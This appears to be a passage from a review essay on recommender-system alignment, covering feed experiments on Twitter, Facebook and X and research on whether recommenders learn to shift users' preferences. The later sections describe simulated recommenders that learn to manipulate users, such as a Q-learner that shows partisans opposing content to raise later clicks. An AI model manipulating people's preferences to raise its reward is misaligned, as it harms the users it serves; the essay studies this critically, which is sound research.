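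That answer is right, but it applies to thick models as well. Somebody has to decide that love is a value and a passing fad is not, and a teenager may reasonably disagree. Edelman and colleagues would say that their method at least makes such judgements explicit, so people can argue about them. This is an advantage over a click log, which hides the judgement in the choice of data. Practical objections may prove harder to meet. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. The Netflix engineer remarked that only a small fraction of users give even a star rating, so long interviews would reach very few of them. A ranker must also still put items in order, so engineers would eventually have to compress the richer description into a score. Thick models seem more promising for choosing and checking a feed's objective than for replacing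 it.

### A definition for systems without goals

A narrow system is aligned to the extent that the behaviour its objective produces, in the conditions where people use it, serves the parties it affects. This definition is more useful for narrow systems than one that asks whether an AI is trying to do what we want, because a narrow system may not try to do anything. To apply it, an auditor has to name the parties and say which of Gabriel's targets counts as serving them. For example, a video feed might be well aligned with its viewers' expressed intentions but badly aligned with the interests of the people in the videos.

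The auditor can check for three kinds of failure. The objective may rise while people do worse, as when viewers click on videos that disappoint them. The system's behaviour may depart from the objective, as when a ranker has learned to favour length and creators begin to pad their videos. Or the system may serve some parties while harming others unacceptably, for which Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering provides a minimum standard. YouTube's use of star ratings from viewer surveys addresses the first failure but not the third, because a bystander humiliated in a clip never receives the survey.

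This definition can be applied without deciding whether the system has goals. Under it, a feed's alignment depends on the values the feed realises, whatever its designers intended. The definition is therefore little help in assigning blame, since two feeds may be equally misaligned even if one operator planned the harm and the other could not have foreseen it.

The definition also doesn't specify who should decide. Korinek and Balwit observe that an altruist who sincerely tried to carry out society's wishes would become a dictator once those wishes changed, unless some democratic process could correct the altruist. Until then, the altruist's feed might meet the definition perfectly, even though the people it affected had no say in it. The definition also provides no way to choose between versions A and B of the feed, or to decide what to do if the feed changes the preferences that the auditor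 is using as a standard.

Finally, it leaves out why a system behaves well. Dung distinguishes an AI that shares its designers' goals from one that does what they want only because they control it. The difference hardly matters for a formula that sorts videos, which has no other plans to pursue if the controls fail. It would matter a great deal for a system that had such plans, and behaviour alone might not reveal the difference.

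## What engagement-ranked feeds do

To judge whether an engagement-ranked feed serves its users, researchers have to compare it with something else. Many use a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. This is only a baseline, since it favours accounts that post often and may bury posts the reader would have been glad to see. Other studies ask people what they wanted, or re-order their feeds by another standard.

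### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of the same people's Twitter timelines at the same moment. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users who visited the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

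The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations. As a rough guide, if two groups follow bell curves 0.06 standard deviations apart, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one 52% of the time. At 0.75 standard deviations apart, this rises to 70%.

| Participants' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
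|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement timeline's political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, each by 0.24. After reading them, readers felt worse about the other side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own. Milli and her co-authors had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings partly by whether people come back. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

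The last row of the table is the most relevant to alignment. Users liked the engagement timeline slightly better overall but liked its political tweets clearly less, so the gain must come from the rest of the feed. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement timeline. For political tweets, the ranking therefore seems to have followed what people did rather than what they said they wanted.

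Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by *stated preference*, or what people say they want when asked. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, with 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The tweets in the resulting timeline expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the timeline had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents, and hostility fell because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without showing people more tweets from their own side.

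Some of these participants had time to think and still asked for attacks on their opponents, which suggests that impulse may not be the only reason hostile posts succeed.

The audit captured one moment, so it cannot show the effects of months of reading. Its participants were younger than Twitter's users in a national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more likely to be Democrats. They rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. Twitter's ranking had also influenced whom they followed, so the chronological timeline partly reflected that ranking.

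### The Meta experiments of 2020

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects over a longer period. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta moved some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they moved some of their time to other platforms, and that their use of TikTok rose by 36% and of YouTube by 20% over the study.

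The chronological feed was better than Facebook's own feed by some measures and worse by others. It cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw, and content from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

These changes had no significant effect on political knowledge, disagreement on issues, or *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one. Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no measurable effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

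Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes the chronological-feed team's conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects". Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, responded to the studies by saying there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization".

Both statements go further than the evidence. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham calculates from the experiments that changing the ranking shifted affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. He argues that small effects on individuals in a short experiment are consistent with a large effect on a whole country over decades, although he sees other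 reasons to doubt that social media had such an effect.

The control group's feed was also unusual, because Meta had temporarily made it safer. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's own feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and his co-authors found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over roughly the same period.

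If the two measures were comparable, and the whole 24% fall came from the emergency changes, Facebook's normal feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. That would still favour the algorithm, but by half as much. The published study did not report the changes, and the public still doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of them.

Iyer also cautions that three months may be too short, and that people with a chronological feed still saw posts their friends had found through the ordinary ranking. Michael Wagner, the academic whom Meta's partners asked to observe the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

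### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta team studied what happens when people lose an engagement-ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also covers what happens when people gain one. The researchers could study this without X's help because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed.

In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between users who had to switch feeds and those who kept the same one.

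| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Opposed Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the figures in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization, party loyalty or life satisfaction.

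The feeds' content helps to explain the change in opinions. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one, which had more entertainment and more posts from political activists. The share of conservative posts was also higher in the algorithmic feed, at 17.1% compared with 14.6%. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. After the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

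Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off had so little effect because people already followed the accounts it had shown them and kept reading them. The data fit this explanation but do not rule out another. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news than other users. Adjusting for such traits did not change the results, but these users may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

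The findings also come from one platform under one owner, and X could have changed its ranking during the study without telling anyone. Most participants reported their own compliance, and about 85% said they had mostly kept to the assigned feed. The rightward shift is therefore weak evidence about engagement ranking in general, because a platform with different users or a different formula might shift opinion another way or not at all. The findings are stronger evidence that a feed can change opinions on current events without changing people's feelings about the parties.

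### The default rankings against five alternatives

A chronological feed is only one possible replacement for engagement ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five others on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, using a browser extension to alter the feeds of consenting American desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 people analysed, 2,729 kept the platforms' default rankings. For the others, the extension moved up constructive posts, with or without moving down toxic ones, replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or appealed to both parties, or added news from credible sources.

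Under the five replacement rankings, active time fell by an average of 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. X's default ranking was evidently not maximising the time people spent, which is less surprising given that its formula also rewards replies, reposts and other actions. Stray and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume every platform has reached the point where any further gain for society would mean losing business.

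Users reported worse experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks with the alternative feeds than with the defaults, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index. Most of the drop came from adding news and challenging stereotypes, perhaps because bad news and uncomfortable posts were unpleasant to read or displaced posts that people valued. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down produced no significant drop. The study found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

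The alternatives also reduced affective polarization, by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 0-to-100 scale of how warmly people feel about each party, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points. This gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the change would reverse two and a half years of growth.

This finding is tentative. It was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the team had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. The estimates for all five rankings did point the same way, though. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and co-authors also found a two-point shift in feelings about the other party in a ten-day experiment that raised or lowered posts expressing partisan hostility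 in the feeds of 1,256 X users.

Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in the larger study, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension could not change the feeds on participants' phones, where most people use social media, so changing all their feeds could have larger effects.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Participants in the Twitter audit rated their feelings about their opponents immediately after reading each tweet, while Guess and Gauthier and their co-authors asked about general attitudes after weeks or months. A post can make someone briefly angry at the other party without changing their general attitude towards it. Milli and her co-authors acknowledge that the feelings they recorded may not last.

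Switching the algorithm off had no significant political effect in either the Meta experiments or the X experiment. The effects on X appeared when people who had been doing without the algorithm switched to it, which the Meta experiments never tested. The Meta experiments also concentrated on polarization and knowledge, while the effects on X were on opinions about policies and current events. The direction of the switch and the outcomes studied therefore explain more of the difference in results than the platform does, at least until someone tests switching the algorithm on for Facebook users.

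The reduction in polarization that Stray and his co-authors found may not conflict with the earlier results. Their estimate of 0.027 standard deviations is below the limit of 0.03 that Cunningham derived from Meta's experiments, so an effect of that size could have gone undetected in 2020. The alternative feeds also targeted hostility, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these effects may have partly cancelled out.

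The importance of 0.027 standard deviations depends on the comparison. By Cunningham's figure of 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, it equals about one year of growth in polarization, not two and a half. The two estimates come from surveys that define polarization somewhat differently, and neither supports a claim that ranking is the main cause.

Leaving a platform may have effects that changing its feed does not. Gauthier and his co-authors cite an experiment in which giving up Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Unlike someone who only changes the ranking, someone who leaves loses contact with every account they follow.

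None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everybody. When a few thousand people get a different feed, politicians and video makers keep making content for the old one, but a platform-wide change gives them a reason to adapt. Evidence of that has to come from cases where a company changed its metric, even though they had no control group.

### Two changes of metric

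When YouTube replaced clicks with watch time as its ranking metric in 2012, views fell by 20%, which shows that the two metrics favoured different videos. Views would be expected to fall under any ranking that no longer optimised for clicks, so the drop does not show that viewers were better off. The average view had to last 25% longer to keep total watch time level, but viewers could have spent the extra minutes watching a good documentary or a padded introduction.

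YouTube later used satisfaction surveys, which at least provided evidence beyond its viewing logs. But the company chose the questions and decided how much weight to give the answers relative to watch time. Outsiders have mostly studied a different complaint, that YouTube's recommendations lead people to extreme videos. Milli and her co-authors summarise research which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so viewers' own choices may explain much of what they watch.

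Facebook's change went less well. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. To justify the change, he said research suggested that connecting with people we care about is good for our well-being, while passively reading or watching may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

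According to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in September 2021, Facebook measured success with a points system in which a like was worth one point, a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment or message thirty. A substantial comment earned the same thirty points whether it was friendly or insulting. The documents gave a decline in comments and original posts as a second motive for the change.

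According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers found that the new ranking rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties had adapted to it. Parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because those now reached more people. One team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The later experiments could not measure how the people writing posts responded to the ranking in this way. However, this evidence comes from the parties' own accounts, and they had an interest in blaming Facebook.

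Staff proposed changes. The Journal reported that Facebook reduced the weight given to predicted reshares for political and health content, but that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this to other posts if it significantly reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase. The metric was originally a proxy for well-being, but the company was now judging a remedy for harm partly by its effect on that metric.

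Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. It also said that people will find ways to exploit any ranking. The point about history is fair, and the experiments partly support it, since they found only small effects on polarization. But the internal researchers had claimed only that the formula rewarded divisive posts, which could be true even though American partisanship is older than Facebook.

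Facebook and YouTube each changed metrics because they thought the old one rewarded shallow use, and each picked one that seemed closer to what people valued. Facebook's new metric was more exposed than YouTube's to the problem of angry replies, which X later acknowledged. YouTube's watch time has different weaknesses, but it falls when a viewer is angry enough to leave.

### Functional misalignment

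Lerman's general explanation for cases like these is *functional misalignment*, a systematic mismatch between the predictions of observable behaviour that a system is optimised to make and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. It is "functional" because the system is working as its engineers designed it. Lerman names three mechanisms: training favours fast reactions over reflection, behaviour and recommendations feed back into each other, and these loops produce harm across whole populations.

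The evidence for the three is uneven. For the first, the Twitter audit found more anger in the engagement timeline, and political tweets that users wanted less. That would be expected if the ranking had learned users' quick reactions, but the audit did not test whether such reactions are easier to predict, which is the distinctive part of Lerman's argument. Lerman also summarises the audit as showing that optimising for engagement reduces users' satisfaction, but the audit found this only for political tweets. Users were slightly more satisfied with the engagement timeline as a whole.

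There is better evidence for feedback effects. The MusicLab experiment showed that early luck can determine which songs succeed, and the X experiment provides evidence from a real feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed changed whom people followed, which changed what they would see later. The X experiment did not examine what happens when a company retrains its model on the resulting behaviour.

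Lerman's largest claims, about polarization and mental health, are the least well tested. The field experiments found small or undetectable effects on affective polarization. Neither the X experiment nor the test of five alternative rankings found an effect on well-being, but both studied adults, and Lerman is mainly concerned about teenagers. Lerman argues that people tend to copy those with high status, so a feed that learns to show idealised bodies will hold teenagers' attention while making them unhappy with their own bodies. Lerman cites evidence that TikTok shows more dieting videos to people with eating disorders than to others. That could mean the feed worsens the illness or that it has detected it, and either would be a reason for concern. Lerman accepts that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health.

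Lerman concludes that collecting more behavioural data will not fix a feed, that more accurate prediction may make it worse, and that publishing the algorithm will leave its effects in place. The first two conclusions are sound for a feed that optimises only for clicks, because predicting clicks more accurately does not help if clicks are the wrong goal. They are too strong if "data" includes surveys, which Lerman recommends. The third needs qualifying, because although X's published weights did not change anyone's feed by themselves, they let outsiders see how heavily X's algorithm rewarded replies.

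Lerman also claims that some values, such as diversity of opinion, cannot be protected by adding them to an engagement objective and require limits on the feedback loop itself. Nobody has tested this claim. The experiments with alternative rankings suggest that changing what a feed promotes can do some good, but they did not measure whether the benefits last once authors and models adapt.

### The case for engagement

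People seem to value engagement-ranked feeds in some sense. When Meta removed the ranking, its users spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube. On X, people who were given the algorithmic feed were less likely to cut back on using it. People behaved this way for weeks, though they could have stopped at any time, so the ranking probably gave them something they wanted.

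People may return to a feed without valuing it, as smokers return to cigarettes. Minutes spent in one evening are weak evidence of value, for the reasons Kleinberg and his co-authors gave about impulsive choices. Returning over months is better evidence because people have more chances to reconsider, and some researchers now model returns separately from clicks. This evidence is still imperfect, since people may keep using a site they dislike because their friends or customers are there. Someone who returns every day may also value the football posts but regret reading the political ones.

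Self-reports also provide some support for engagement ranking. Users in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the engagement timeline overall, and users in the 2024 experiment reported slightly better experiences with the default rankings than with the alternatives. These differences are small, but a critic who uses surveys to show that engagement ranking fails has to accept these findings as well as the one on political tweets.

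A chronological feed does not reliably reduce engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen to retweets without algorithmic ranking. In the simulation, a chronological feed reduced retweets by 1.5 per user on average but increased them in about a third of the months. This was not a trial, and the model assumes that users could see only those leading accounts they had already retweeted. Even so, it suggests that a single short experiment could find either feed more engaging, depending on the month in which it was run.

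Engagement also has practical advantages. Every user produces it, including the majority who will never answer a survey, and it costs nothing to collect. Survey results depend on who replies. Suppose 100,000 people watch a video and 60% are glad they did. If 1% of those viewers answer a survey and 3% of the rest do, the company gets 600 favourable answers and 1,200 unfavourable ones, and would conclude that only a third of viewers were glad.

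Paying people to answer, as the Twitter audit did, reduces that problem but adds others. Participants answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row and may have tired, although the audit excluded those who failed attention checks. Asking about every tweet also draws attention to ones people would normally scroll past. Some participants may describe the reader they would like to be. Someone who tells a survey that they want more foreign news may be sincere and still skip it every evening, and it is not obvious whether the feed should follow their answer or their behaviour.

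A survey can also measure users' preferences accurately and still be a poor guide for ranking a feed. The stated-preference timeline in the Twitter audit gave people more of what they asked for, but some of them asked for fewer posts from their opponents and just as many attacks on those opponents. A platform that ranked by those answers would please its users but do little for the people under attack, whose views neither the survey nor the engagement log recorded.

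## Whether recommenders change what their users want

The X experiment found that a feed can change its users' opinions. Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), that a recommender can learn to change people because doing so raises its score. He says that the way to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like to click on, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes another line, in which he says that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the claim bold and surprising and asks what supports it.

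A user's predictability helps a feed only if it leads to clicks, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable. But suppose one person wants football on half their evenings and cookery on the rest, in no particular order, while another wants football every evening. A feed with room for one item will please the first person half the time and the second every time, so it would get more clicks by making the first person want football every evening too.

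Russell's claim raises three questions: whether the objective rewards changing users, whether training leads the system to learn to do so, and whether real users change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws a similar distinction. It calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does it. Whether users change is a separate question, because a system could pursue such an incentive and fail if people are stubborn, and people could change under a system that gained nothing from it.

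### A loss now for a gain later

Suppose a feed makes recommendations in two periods. Neutral content earns 1 in each. Shifting content earns only 0.8 now, but it changes the user's tastes so that more of the same earns 1.5 later. If the feed discounts the later period by a factor γ, the totals are:

neutral = 1 + γ

shifting = 0.8 + 1.5γ

Shifting content scores 0.2 less than neutral content in the first period and 0.5 more in the second. A ranker that weights the second period by γ therefore picks shifting content if 0.5γ is greater than 0.2, or γ is above 0.4. A ranker that optimises only for the present has a γ of 0 and picks the neutral item. With a γ of 0.9, shifting content totals 2.15 and neutral content 1.90. If the change in tastes were permanent and the feed ran indefinitely, a γ above about 0.29 would be enough, because the loss would occur once and the gain would recur in every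 later period.

Whether a recommender has an incentive to change what its users want depends heavily on how they respond. If content that shifts their preferences earned 1.1 later instead of 1.5, showing it would not be worthwhile in the two-period case at any discount factor between 0 and 1. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the code alone whether the incentive is present.

A short-sighted ranker is also only part of a system that includes the company's process for choosing it. Suppose a company tests a ranker that shows neutral content against one that shows shifting content. The neutral ranker scores higher in an experiment that ends after one period, by 1 to 0.8, but the shifting ranker scores higher over both periods, by 2.3 to 2. If the company runs the longer experiment and keeps the better performer, it will choose the ranker that changes people, even though neither ranker looks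 ahead.

### Simulations with invented users

Researchers have studied the mechanism mainly with simulated users. In the three studies described here, they assumed how users would respond to recommendations instead of observing real responses. Their results are therefore evidence about what training methods can find, not about how real people behave.

Krueger and his co-authors studied whether a system that is supposed to ignore the future actually does. In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a whole point in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never cooperate.

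Ordinary learners behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts their settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier were now scoring well and got copied. Even without a population, a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It had learned a correlation between its current and previous moves. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee that a system will behave as if the future did not matter.

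The same team also built a small simulated news feed. In it, showing a user an article always increased their interest in its topic, and how much the top article interested them affected how likely they were to return. Recommenders with population-based training learned to predict clicks accurately sooner. They also changed users' interests faster and further, although this extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the audience. An audience can therefore become more predictable because less predictable users leave, even if nobody's interests change.

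Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated feed.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that are meant to plan ahead. They define *user tampering* as a recommender manipulating people's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the system has an "instrumental goal" of affecting opinions, which means only that it can affect them and would earn more reward by doing so. The system "exploits" tampering only if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect preferences.

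Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They assumed that seeing the opposing side's content makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's, up to a 75% chance. They based this on research which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, though they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified.

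Suppose each right-wing item multiplies this user's chance of clicking on left-wing content by 1.25. Thirty left-wing items in a row would get 12 clicks on average without changing the user. Showing three right-wing items first would raise the chance to the 75% limit, and 27 left-wing items would then bring the total to about 20.6 clicks.

The Q-learner found a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing content for the second quarter and left-wing content for the second half, and did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, because none of the content it could show would polarise that user. The same pattern appeared with partisan users who were not part of its training.

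A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs still led to tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. The result also suggests that an operator might be able to give up tampering without losing much reward, at least if real users resembled the simulated ones.

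### Penalising changes in preference

Ideally, an operator would know how a ranker will change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose training a model on records of past choices to forecast how preferences would develop under a new ranker. They then penalise changes that they have no particular reason to trust.

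To do this, they need a standard for acceptable change. One candidate is the user's initial preferences, but people's tastes change anyway. They therefore add "natural" preferences, those the user would develop if the recommendations were random. The penalised ranker gets credit for engagement and for showing items the user would have valued under each standard.

In their simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle. All users start near 130 degrees. Their choices are less random near 80 and 270 degrees, so a feed can get more engagement from users there. Users also drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The table gives each ranker's average total when the researchers used the simulated users' true behaviour.

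| Ranker | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the present | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks only at the present, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by pushing users' preferences into one region, where they watched things that had no value by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, but less far. So removing a recommender's incentive to change people does not prevent it from changing them.

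The penalty greatly reduced the shift. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30% for the ranker that plans ahead, which few companies would consider slight. The penalised rankers' good results in the last two columns are also partly to be expected, because their training rewarded exactly those quantities.

A real operator would have to rely on forecasts. When the researchers trained the rankers on their learned model of users, they estimated the unpenalised ranker's total across the three measures at 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. They estimated the penalised ranker's total at 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The forecasts still put the two rankers in the right order. Carroll and colleagues add that they chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this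 property.

### Evidence from real users

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that studies of real users observe real behaviour, but usually for short periods and within limits that platforms set, while simulations can run for as long as researchers like but depend on their assumptions. The most important effects are the hardest to observe because preferences may take years to change.

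There is good reason to think that what people see affects them. Carroll and his co-authors cite experiments in which changes to displayed content altered people's moods, beliefs and preferences. Russell's claim also requires that the recommender favour changes in users because they lead to more reward, which these experiments were not designed to test.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomised field experiment, comes closer to showing whether recommenders change what users want. It studied a temporary content moderation campaign that a platform ran to promote social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from their new behaviour and changed what it showed them, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. This is evidence that a recommender can sustain a change in users' behaviour after its original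 cause is gone.

But the platform started the change, and the recommender only perpetuated it. It is also unclear whether the users' preferences changed at all. The paper suggests that such campaigns could help platforms discover latent preferences, in which case some users may already have liked the newly recommended content but never been shown it. Click logs look much the same whether users have acquired a new taste or are being shown content that suits an existing one.

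Audits with test accounts avoid this confusion, because the researchers decide what each account likes. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), some accounts began with equal interest in a neutral topic and a polarising one. Soon around 70% of TikTok's recommendations were on the two topics, almost all of them on the neutral one. For climate change, vaccines and the flat earth, the feed drifted towards neutral content and followed the account's interest less strongly. This counts against the idea that TikTok pushes everyone towards divisive subjects. The audit cannot show whether the recommendations would have changed what a person wants, because test accounts have no preferences of their own.

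Real people can also resist a recommender's influence. In the theoretical model of *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users who notice their opinions drifting consume less of what the platform recommends. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly. The partisans that Kasirzadeh and Evans invented could not cut back, so they sat through articles they disliked for a quarter of a session, when many real users would have closed the app. But people can only resist a change they notice, and a gradual one may be hard to spot.

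A more direct test would randomly assign people to a ranker that plans ahead or one that does not, keep them on it for months, and then offer both groups the same varied selection. Russell's claim would have strong support if the choices of people with the ranker that plans ahead had shifted, relative to the other group's, towards whatever earned that ranker more engagement. Such an experiment would raise ethical problems because it would expose people to the manipulation it was meant to detect. In 2022 Carroll and his co-authors wrote that researchers had yet to measure how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Newer studies have only partly filled that gap. The danger is credible enough for operators to test for, but the evidence does not establish that feeds change users' preferences in this way.

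### Earlier or later preferences

If a feed can change what people want, "aligned with the user's preferences" no longer has one meaning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order her some. An assistant that maximised her future satisfaction might even learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she would then be easier to satisfy. She would end up truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

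The two-period feed shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose the user would value shifting content at 0.8 each time with their original tastes, but with their changed tastes would value it at 1.5 and neutral content at 0.5.

| Whose judgement counts | Neutral content | Shifting content |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original tastes throughout | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| The user's tastes at each moment | 2.0 | 2.3 |
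| The changed tastes throughout | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect use the middle row, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing them to him scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that. Over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is always to convert him.

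Sticking to the original preferences is not safe either. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial wishes will keep him one. A therapy chatbot could keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy patterns of thought because the patient endorsed them at the start. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a milder case, in which someone takes up politics of their own accord and would be badly served by a feed that still relied on an old model of their interests.

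Carroll and his co-authors compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing. They also point out that good and bad influence cannot be told apart mathematically. If the system had led Bob to opera instead of conspiracy theories, and he had expected to hate it but came to love it, the numbers could be identical, yet most people would think the system had done him a favour. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory.

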